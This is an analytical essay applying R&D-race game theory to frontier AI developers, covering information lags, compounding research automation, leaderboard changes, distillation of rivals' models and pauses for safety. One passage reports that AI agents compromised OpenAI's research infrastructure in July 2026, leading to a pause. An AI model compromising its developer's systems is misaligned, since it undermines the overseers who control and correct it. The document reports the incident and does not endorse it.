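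A follower half a step behind may still try to catch up. If it succeeds, the firms are level, with two and a half steps left. They then need three short periods of sprinting, costing 5 each, so the position is worth 52 − 15 = 37. The leader goes slowly with probability 5/37, or about 0.14, and the follower quits with probability 0.98.

The next table extends this by one stage. The leader is always three steps from the finish, and the follower is as far behind as it can be without being certain to quit.

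| Information lag | Largest gap at which the follower may compete | Chance that the leader goes slowly | Chance that the follower quits | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 1 step | 24% | 96% | 89.8 |
| Half a period | ½ step | 14% | 98% | 91.0 |
| A quarter of a period | ¼ step | 7% | 99% | 91.5 |

Halving the lag halves the gap that the follower can tolerate. Any lead, however small, makes the follower quit if the lag is short enough. As the lag approaches zero, the firms compete only if they are exactly level, which is epsilon-preemption. The leader's profit rises towards the 92 it would make alone, because it spends less time guarding its lead before it learns whether the follower is still in the race.

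The tolerated gap is the most ground a follower can gain before the leader sees it, which equals the lag multiplied by the difference between the sprinting speed and the slow pace. In this model a sprint is twice as fast as the slow pace, so the gap equals the work done at the slow pace during one lag. If firms learn of each other's progress every six months, a follower up to six months behind at the slow pace may compete, and one a year behind quits. If sprinting were only 50% faster, the follower could gain only three months of ground in that time.

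### What a bigger prize changes

A follower two or more steps behind is sure to lose, because it would still be behind when the leader learned of its progress. As in the step race with full visibility, a more valuable patent doesn't stop such a follower from quitting, even when two level firms could both expect a profit from racing to the end.

A more valuable patent leads firms that are level or one step apart to compete farther from the finish. If the patent is worth 208 instead of 104, k̄ rises from 10 to 20. Level firms then sprint from up to 20 steps away, and a follower one step behind may sprint when the leader has as many as 19 steps to go. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the two firms in their model duplicate each other's work, so the extra effort is wasteful unless an earlier discovery is worth the added cost.

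Their formula implies that, at any given position where the follower already competes, a more valuable patent makes the follower work less hard on average and makes leapfrogging less likely. They say it has the opposite effects. With the leader three steps from the finish and the follower four, doubling the patent's value raises the follower's chance of quitting from 96% to 98%. The leader's chance of going slowly falls from 24% to 11%, and the follower's chance of drawing level in that period falls from 1% to 0.2%.

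This happens because the leader would now lose 98 instead of 46 if the follower drew level, while it would still lose only 2 by sprinting needlessly. The leader therefore guards against a smaller risk, and the follower can keep it uncertain by sprinting even less often. With a bigger prize, a close follower tries to catch up from more positions but is less likely to succeed from each one.

### When being behind is worth something

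A follower's expected profit is zero in every position covered by Proposition 3, however small the gap and however long the lag. Fudenberg and colleagues call this feature striking and warn against relying on it. They expect it to fail if the lag is long enough and the discovery itself is uncertain enough.

Fudenberg and colleagues support this with an extreme case. If the lag is infinite, firms never learn anything about each other during the race, so each might as well choose its whole research plan at the start. Lee and Wilde's 1980 model has an equilibrium of this kind in which several firms can make a profit. Fudenberg and colleagues say that one could easily give firms in that model some useful experience and let one start slightly ahead, and that both could still profit, but they don't work out such a race.

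The earlier example, in which two firms learn about each other only after almost three years of secret work, is similar. The follower still expects a profit because discovery is random, so it can win without catching up.

Fudenberg and colleagues believe that adding random discovery to the model with lags would leave its main results intact. This is compatible with their warning if the lag is short, because the leader can then respond to any gain by the follower before it matters much. They don't quantify how long a lag, or how much uncertainty, would make a follower's position valuable.

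### Progress that stays secret

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies firms that never see each other's progress. Each firm's invention improves at random, and the firm decides when to patent it. As time passes without a patent, each firm grows more afraid that its rival is about to file, so it becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention. The race still lasts longer on average than it would if progress were public, because firms that can see each other's progress rush to file first. The model covers when to patent but not whether to quit, because its assumptions make patenting at once better than dropping out.

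Secrecy can also hide a firm's exit. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that a firm that misses its rival's exit may keep working and either win with a project that was bound to fail or quit too late. In the 1983 model, the follower quits because it expects to gain nothing by staying, whether or not the leader notices. If the leader notices late, the only effect is that it spends more than it has to.

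The delay does more harm when a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. If the delay is long on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, because the first to stop would fall behind while its rival kept working and raising the risk. If the average delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to see the other stop first.

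A lag can also help a firm create a lead. In the model of AI developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can't see its rival's newest technology until the rival releases it. Suppose two level firms are both working at a safe speed g, below their maximum speed of 1. If one switches to full speed, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other finds out, where L is the lag. The other can then speed up too, but only to the same speed, so it can't close the gap unless the leader slows down.

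At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to the safe speed only if the lag is below a critical length, because a longer lag makes breaking away more profitable. When the risk is low enough, they can't keep to the safe speed at any lag, and when the risk is high enough, they always can. The firm left behind doesn't quit in any of these cases. Research has no direct cost in this model, and a firm earns money from the technology it already has, so quitting would save it nothing.

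## Whether compounding AI research keeps the leader ahead

In the main 1983 model, a year of work adds one year of experience, however much a firm already has. AI research may work differently because of *compounding research automation*, in which AI systems do AI research and better systems speed up the development of still better ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that improves AI software as one of several feedback loops that might speed up progress. The leading developer gets the better systems first, so compounding seems to help the leader even when the lead is small.

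To see what it does to a lead, let A be a developer's research capability, which takes the place of experience, and suppose that

dA/dt = k·A^β

k is how fast the developer would progress if A were 1, and it depends mainly on computing power. The exponent β is the strength of the feedback. If β is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and A grows at a constant rate, like experience in the 1983 model. If β is 1, doubling a developer's capability doubles its speed, and if β is 2, doubling capability quadruples speed.

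### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Suppose two developers have the same constant k, and the follower is now where the leader was three months ago. Over the next month, the follower will make the same progress the leader made in the month after reaching that point. The *time lead*, the number of months the follower is behind, therefore stays at three, whatever β is.

The *capability lead*, the ratio of the two developers' capabilities on the same date, does depend on β. If β is 2, the equation implies that 1/A falls by k in each unit of time, so A = 1/(kT), where T is the time left until 1/A reaches zero and the formula makes A infinite. When the leader has 24 months left and the follower has 27, the ratio is 27/24, or 1.125. When the leader has three months left, the follower has six, and the ratio is 2.

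| β | How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by the follower's, for a three-month time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | With the square of the time since the leader started near zero | 1.78 after one year, 1.31 after two, 1.11 after five |
| 1 | It doubles at a fixed interval, here four months | 1.68 throughout |
| 2 | It diverges on a fixed date | 1.125 with 24 months left, 2 with three months left, 7 with half a month left |

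Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which uses the same equation with r for the exponent, treats the date of divergence as a sign that something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then, rather than as a forecast. One candidate is the time it takes to get from one system to its successor. If that time can't fall below some minimum, growth settles into a fast exponential, and later levels off if capability has a ceiling.

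A lead that stays at three months can still produce a very large gap in capability during the exponential phase. If capability doubled every twelve days instead of every four months, the leader would be about 180 times as capable as the follower. Near a ceiling, the ratio would fall back towards 1.

The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking the logarithm of a scale turns the β = 1 case into β = 0. Changing the scale doesn't affect a time lead or the order of the developers, provided that both scales rank their systems the same way.

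### A secure order is enough

Epsilon-preemption requires the leader to stay ahead, but the lead doesn't have to grow. If the chance of making the decisive discovery rises with A and two developers have the same k, the leader reaches every level of A first, including its point of no return. This holds for all three values of β in the table. Compounding changes how quickly the chance of discovery rises, but Proposition 1 already allows it to rise at any speed, and the proposition's other conditions still apply.

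A very small lead also stays small for most of the race. If β is 2 and the leader is one week ahead, the leader is only 1% more capable with two years left and doesn't become twice as capable until the last week. So the follower can't see much of a gap while most of its spending is still to come, and it would have to quit because of what it expects to happen later.

A widening gap can also discourage a follower by reducing its chance of making the discovery while it is still behind, but this effect comes from a large lead, so it isn't epsilon-preemption.

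The capability ratio matters most when luck can change the order. In the β = 2 case, a follower three months behind would draw level when the leader has 24 months left if a lucky result raised its capability by 12.5%. When the leader has three months left, the follower would need to double its capability. The required gain stays at 68% when β is 1 and shrinks over time when β is 1/2. So if lucky results raise capability by the same percentage throughout the race, the leader's position becomes safer over time under strong feedback and less safe under weak feedback. Even strong feedback gives a small lead little protection early in the race.

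### When the developers have different computing power

A developer with a larger k can overtake without luck. Take β = 2 again, and suppose the leader has 12 months left. A follower with 0.8 of its capability and 1.5 times its k has 12/(0.8 × 1.5) = 10 months left. It draws level after six months and stays ahead from then on. If it starts with 0.6 of the leader's capability, it has 13.3 months left and never catches up.

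For any β above 1, the follower overtakes only if

k_F/k_L > (A_L/A_F)^(β − 1)

where F stands for the follower and L for the leader. The next table gives the smallest advantage in k that the follower needs.

| Follower's capability as a share of the leader's | β = 1 or less | β = 1.2 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Any advantage | 1.05 times | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | Any advantage | 1.11 times | 1.29 times | 1.67 times |
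| 0.4 | Any advantage | 1.20 times | 1.58 times | 2.50 times |

If β is 1 or less, a follower that keeps any advantage in k eventually overtakes the leader, though the race may end first. Suppose β is 1, the leader doubles its capability every four months, and the follower's k is 1.5 times the leader's. The follower then catches up in about two and a half months if it starts at 0.8 of the leader's capability, and in about six months if it starts at 0.6.

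A developer with 1.5 times the computing power may not have 1.5 times the k, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. Forethought sets out a standard growth model in which a developer's AI labour is its computing power C times the efficiency of its software, A. Research output rises with AI labour to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, at a rate d. The model reduces to the same equation, with k proportional to C^λ and β = 1 + λ − d.

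If λ is 0.5, a follower with 1.5 times the computing power has only 1.22 times the k. That is too little to overtake from 0.8 if β is 2. But β can't be 2 in this model, because λ is at most 1 and d is above zero. When β is above 1, the computing power that the follower needs, relative to the leader's, works out as

C_F/C_L > (A_L/A_F)^(1 − d/λ)

Because the exponent is below 1, a follower with enough extra computing power to fully offset its less efficient software will always overtake the leader eventually, and less is often enough. If λ is 0.6 and d is 0.3, a follower at 0.6 of the leader's efficiency needs only 1.29 times the leader's computing power, so 1.5 times is enough. The β = 2 example therefore makes the leader look safer than this model does.

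A follower can build such an advantage quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, computing power grows 1.5-fold in about four months, so a follower could gain a 1.5-fold advantage for a while by opening its data centres four months before the leader opens comparable ones. The proof of Proposition 1 rules out this move by fixing the pace at which firms work.

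Growth in computing power also shortens a time lead when both developers get it on the same dates. Suppose both always have the same k, and it triples every year. A three-month lead then shrinks to a little under one month after a year, whatever β is, because the follower makes the same progress with more computing power than the leader had. The follower never overtakes the leader, so their order is as secure as before.

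Computing power costs money, and a developer with better AI may earn more to spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback loop in their fullest model and consider it obvious that it already operates inside AI firms. The loop raises β. But they also point out that most of the money AI developers spend comes from outside investors rather than revenue. A follower whose investors believe in it can therefore buy a larger k than the revenue from its present capability would pay for.

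### Stopping for two weeks

A leader's k can also fall because the leader chooses or is forced to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It let some other work resume under stronger controls. In August it restricted work on Astra, a new model that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

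If a developer three months ahead of an equally fast rival had stopped all its research for two weeks, it would still have been two and a half months ahead. A developer one week ahead would have lost its lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one developer would change who leads. By this arithmetic, that is true only if the pause lasts longer than the lead. A lead of a few days is hardly secure if a single security incident can cancel it, yet epsilon-preemption would require such a lead to be decisive.

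### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if computing power and the number of human researchers stopped growing. In the equation used here, that happens when β is above 1. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. The last number is how much capability rises with software efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so this number is 6.5 (0.065 divided by 0.01).

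The middle number is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. It would have to be about 15% for the product to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they compare two dates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the product is then

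1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

With a return to research of 1 and a λ of at most 1, this figure implies only that β is between 0.56 and 1. A capability lead would then shrink slowly if both developers had equal computing power, and a follower with a lasting advantage in computing power would eventually pass the leader.

Both the survey answer and the method leave much room for error. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the feedback weaker. But the 9% return per point is an average over more than a year, and they expect the return to be rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, for example, the recent return would be about 19% a point, enough to put β above 1. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of these researchers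 call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Developers can progress quickly by adding chips and people, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI research is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements speed up further research with how quickly that research gets harder. It expresses the comparison as a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles; below 1, its effect dies away. A developer can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up.

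### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

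Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, while β depends on how much a further improvement in AI would speed the work up. The two can differ widely. If AI instantly did the tasks that now take 26% of working time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Further improvement in AI at those tasks would then not make research any faster.

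In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. This is only partly reassuring, because β could exceed 1 while people still do part of the work. METR (2026) had similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

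Counting code avoids some problems with surveys but brings others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that a researcher's total output had more than doubled, assuming the newer code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The Next Web reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If so, a faster coding model would raise output less than the last one did.

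Choosing what to work on is another possible limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, although by April 2026 the company's newest model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons. Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design and develop its successor on its own.

OpenAI's figures show that its researchers use AI heavily but still have to supervise it. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio measures running time, and an agent may achieve more or less than a person in eight hours. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge agents' work on tasks from researchers, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four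 to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a great deal over the same period, so the increase in experiments might have come as much from a larger k as from feedback.

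### When the feedback runs into a limit

Full automation would remove the need for human supervision, but it wouldn't guarantee that β is above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the idea that AI that can do all AI research would start a runaway loop. That depends on whether the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's historical estimates imply that software progress can't keep accelerating without AI's help. Sustained acceleration would therefore depend on AI adding enough research effort.

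Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It predicts that AI will become central to research but that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. Linear progress is the β = 0 case, in which the leader would stay ahead by the same absolute amount, but that lead would matter less and less.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a limit could arise even if AI is very good at part of the research. Suppose that a system needs two processes, that A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, and that their costs add up:

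1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve only A₂. If both developers have an A₁ of 1, while the leader has an A₂ of 100 and the follower has an A₂ of 10, the leader's overall efficiency is 0.99 and the follower's is 0.91. The leader's tenfold lead in the automated part therefore gives it only a 9% lead overall. The follower's human researchers can erase that lead by improving A₁ by 10%.

Computing power for training could be an even harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many advances in AI software bring their full benefit only in large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, once software is too advanced for the available computing power, improving it further adds nothing, and capability rises with the square of computing power. If both developers had reached this point, research experience would no longer decide who was ahead. The one with 1.5 times the computing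 power would be 2.25 times as capable, even if the other had much better software.

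## Whether trailing AI developers can overtake, and what rivals can see

The best publicly available AI model changes every few weeks, although two developers whose research compounds at the same rate would stay in the same order. Epoch AI has identified the model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each date since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

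In the 1983 model, a small lead makes the follower quit only if the leader can be sure of remaining the favourite. Frequent changes of leader would suggest that this condition doesn't hold. The top model on the index changes seven times a year, but the leading company changes less often, because companies often replace their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days without a break.

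The same thing happened in the winter of 2025–26. The next table uses scores Epoch AI published in May 2026. The last column converts each new leader's margin into weeks of progress, using Epoch AI's estimate that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

| Release date | New leader | Company | Score | Margin over the previous leader | Weeks of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
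| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | – | – |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 1.6 | 6 |

Only three of these five changes moved the lead from one company to another, and the margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives a range of 155.1 to 165.4 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 154.4 to 164.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that uncertainty probably affects both models similarly, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the ranges suggest. Still, Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant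 increases. It also warns that scores shift slightly as new data come in and that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

### Changing places without overtaking

Even accurate scores could make a trailing developer appear to have overtaken the leader when it had not. Suppose developer A is always exactly one month ahead of developer B. Both improve steadily and release their best model every three months, with B's releases halfway between A's.

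A releases a model in early January. Six weeks later, B releases one that A could have released in mid-January. It is two weeks better than A's January model, so B takes the public lead. In early April, A releases a model two and a half months better than B's and takes the lead back. The public lead changes every six weeks, though B has never overtaken A. This can go on as long as B's time lag is shorter than the wait between A's release and B's.

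Frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence that time leads are short, but weak evidence that followers pass leaders. Anthropic took 56 days to beat GPT-5.2 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. Google beat GPT-5.3 Codex in 14 days, and OpenAI beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in another 14. GPT-5.4 Pro was harder to match, since Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May both scored lower. A time lead of two to eight weeks seems typical for these three companies' released models.

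In at least one case, the ranking of released models may have differed from the ranking inside the laboratories. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, 117 days later. During that time, OpenAI's o1 lost the top place. On Epoch AI's later figures, o3 scores 147.3, slightly more than the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google released in June 2025. OpenAI may well have had the best model all along, though the o3 it released may have differed from the one it announced.

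GPT-4's lead is the hardest one to explain by release timing. If it reflected how far ahead OpenAI was internally, its rivals were most of a year behind, yet at least one of them kept going and passed GPT-4. That would be hard to reconcile with the prediction that an arbitrarily small lead settles this race.

### Developers further behind

Developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can run them, trail by more. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag, measured as the time since that date, averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

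If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which also corresponds to a little over six months of progress. The best open-weight model in the data, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. It beat GPT-5, then eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old.

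The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones more aggressively. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed American capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States, so the lead has changed hands often but only among American companies. Chinese developers have stayed in the race for years without leading it.

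### Gaining ground without repeating the work

In the 1983 models, a follower has to do all the research the leader has already done. AI developers can avoid this in several ways.

A rival's publications save a developer from repeating failed experiments, and published weights also give it a finished model to study and build on. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, along with a technical report describing it. American companies gain from this openness too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

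Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. In 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta started again with a new laboratory and team. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, about two months of progress behind the leader. A new team can evidently get close to the frontier within a year, but Meta also has a lot of computing power, so this doesn't show how much the recruits' knowledge helped.

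Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capability immediately but doesn't learn how to make the next model. The thief catches up to the stolen model, then falls behind again unless its own research is as fast as the victim's.

The best-documented method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they can also distil a rival's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with it.

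NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from September, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says the practice significantly shortens their development times. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (units of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, so a rival can start copying a model within a few months of its release.

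Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. No model released in 2025 could have helped to train the original V3 either, though DeepSeek may have used such models for later versions. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, and according to Tom's Hardware, China has publicly rejected the claims.

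### What copying can and can't do

A developer that relied entirely on distillation could never overtake the leader, because it would have to wait for the leader to release each model. Suppose the leader uses a new model for two months before releasing it, and the follower takes four months to copy it. The follower is then six months behind what the leader has in-house, however slow its own research is. If the leader's research sped up, its lead in capability would grow, but the follower would still be six months behind.

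To get ahead, the rival needs something besides copying, such as an original idea, more computing power or a pause by the leader. But copying may keep it in the race by making research cheaper. In the 1983 model, lower costs can outweigh a small head start. DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3, which the advisory calls misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation. If so, copying saves less money than that figure suggests.

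Developers can make copying harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. The company restricted access to the reasoning Claude writes out while working on a problem, which is especially useful for training another model. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

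These are Anthropic's own figures, and a fall in the copying it detects could partly mean that copiers have become better at hiding. Tom's Hardware points out that copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Those people used legitimate accounts, so banning fraudulent accounts doesn't prevent this.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems did most of the research, hiring a rival's staff would probably help less. Much of the detailed knowledge would be in the records of experiments the systems ran, and no one researcher would know all of it. Stolen weights would be worth more, because a thief with enough chips to run them would gain a research staff as well as a product.

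Distillation depends on whether the leaders keep selling their best models, and so far they sell very capable ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card (its safety report) for two models launched in November 2026. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first generally available model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation.

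A follower with access to such a model can use it for its own research without needing to distil it. According to the September advisory, MiniMax has already done something similar by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its internal software.

Using the leader's products could help a follower a great deal if research compounds. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months, research speed is proportional to the capability of the AI doing the research (β = 1 in the growth equation), and both developers have the same computing power. A follower that starts six months behind and uses only its own AI stays six months behind. If it can instead use the leader's newest product, which goes on sale two months after the leader starts using it, the follower is only about three months behind after half a year and 2.4 months behind after a year. It can't get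 closer than two months this way.

The leader could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling it. It could also try to stop customers from using the model for AI research, though that is hard to distinguish from other programming. Because gains from automated research compound, sharing a model helps rivals more, so a leader that can afford to forgo the revenue may wait longer before releasing one. That delay would slow copying and make rivals' progress harder to see.

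### What rivals can see, and when

A lead can make a follower quit only if the follower knows about it. Rivals can see each other's releases, prices, benchmark scores and system cards, and they can watch data centres being built long before they start running. They usually can't see which models a developer is using internally, what those models can do or how much computing power goes into each project.

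OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* illustrates how much rivals can learn from a single launch. It gives scores and prices and mentions that many employees already use the smaller model, Sol, as their default. Rivals learned this on 17 November, when the models went on sale, but they did not learn when the employees had started using Sol.

Published scores can also be hard to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model.

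Developers seldom say when they began to use a model, so estimates of the delay before rivals can examine it are rough. For o3, the delay was at least 117 days, the time between announcement and release, although rivals knew throughout that the model existed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Information about research automation can take longer to emerge. Rivals learned how much Claude's share of Anthropic's research had grown between February and August 2026 only when the company published its index after that period ended.

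These delays may be unusually long. A reasonable guess for an important model is one to four months, and even one month is longer than some of the leads companies have had. The public ranking may therefore be out of date when it appears, and two close rivals may each believe they are ahead.

In the 1983 model with an information lag, a follower may compete if it can close the gap before the leader finds out. A developer seven weeks behind needs a lag of at least seven weeks if it can double its pace, or 14 weeks if it can work only 50% faster. At either pace, it could catch up unnoticed if the lag were four months, but not if it were one month. A developer six months behind couldn't do so in any of these cases.

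That model assumes steady progress towards a fixed finish, so these figures compare delays with leads only roughly. They suggest that the leading American companies are too close together, and learn of each other's progress too late, for a small lead to make any of them quit. The assumption that rivals see each other's progress promptly is more plausible for developers further behind, whose lag is large enough for everyone to see.

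### Seeing a rival stop

Visibility can have a very different effect when developers think the technology is dangerous. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured a pause if every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh start *Racing to Ruin* from this exchange and ask why stopping together is so hard.

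In the model, two firms start level and improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still improving its technology, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

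Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped at the same level. If the firm continues, its future profits grow at a proportional rate g, but it risks losing everything at the hazard rate λ. It should continue only while g is greater than λ. Let τ be the first date when λ reaches g.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond τ in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm that stops at τ knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival no longer gains by going on alone. In the 1983 model, by contrast, a follower that sees the leader's progress drops out, and the leader carries on.

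In one of their examples, each firm gets a share of a market. The value of a firm's technology grows at a rate a, the number s measures how strongly market shares depend on being ahead, and the hazard rate is λ₀e^(κt). Then

τ = (1/κ) ln[(a + s/2)/λ₀]

The illustrative values include a = 0.3, s = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4. If time is in years, τ is about 3.5 years. If market shares didn't depend on who was ahead, s would be zero and both firms would stop after one year. The difference comes entirely from the firms' wish to take business from each other.

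The firms might stop before τ. Fudenberg and Koh also find a lower limit, the date at which a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress, about 1.9 years in this example. In every equilibrium, either both firms stop together at τ, or one stops earlier and the other stops later, but still before τ.

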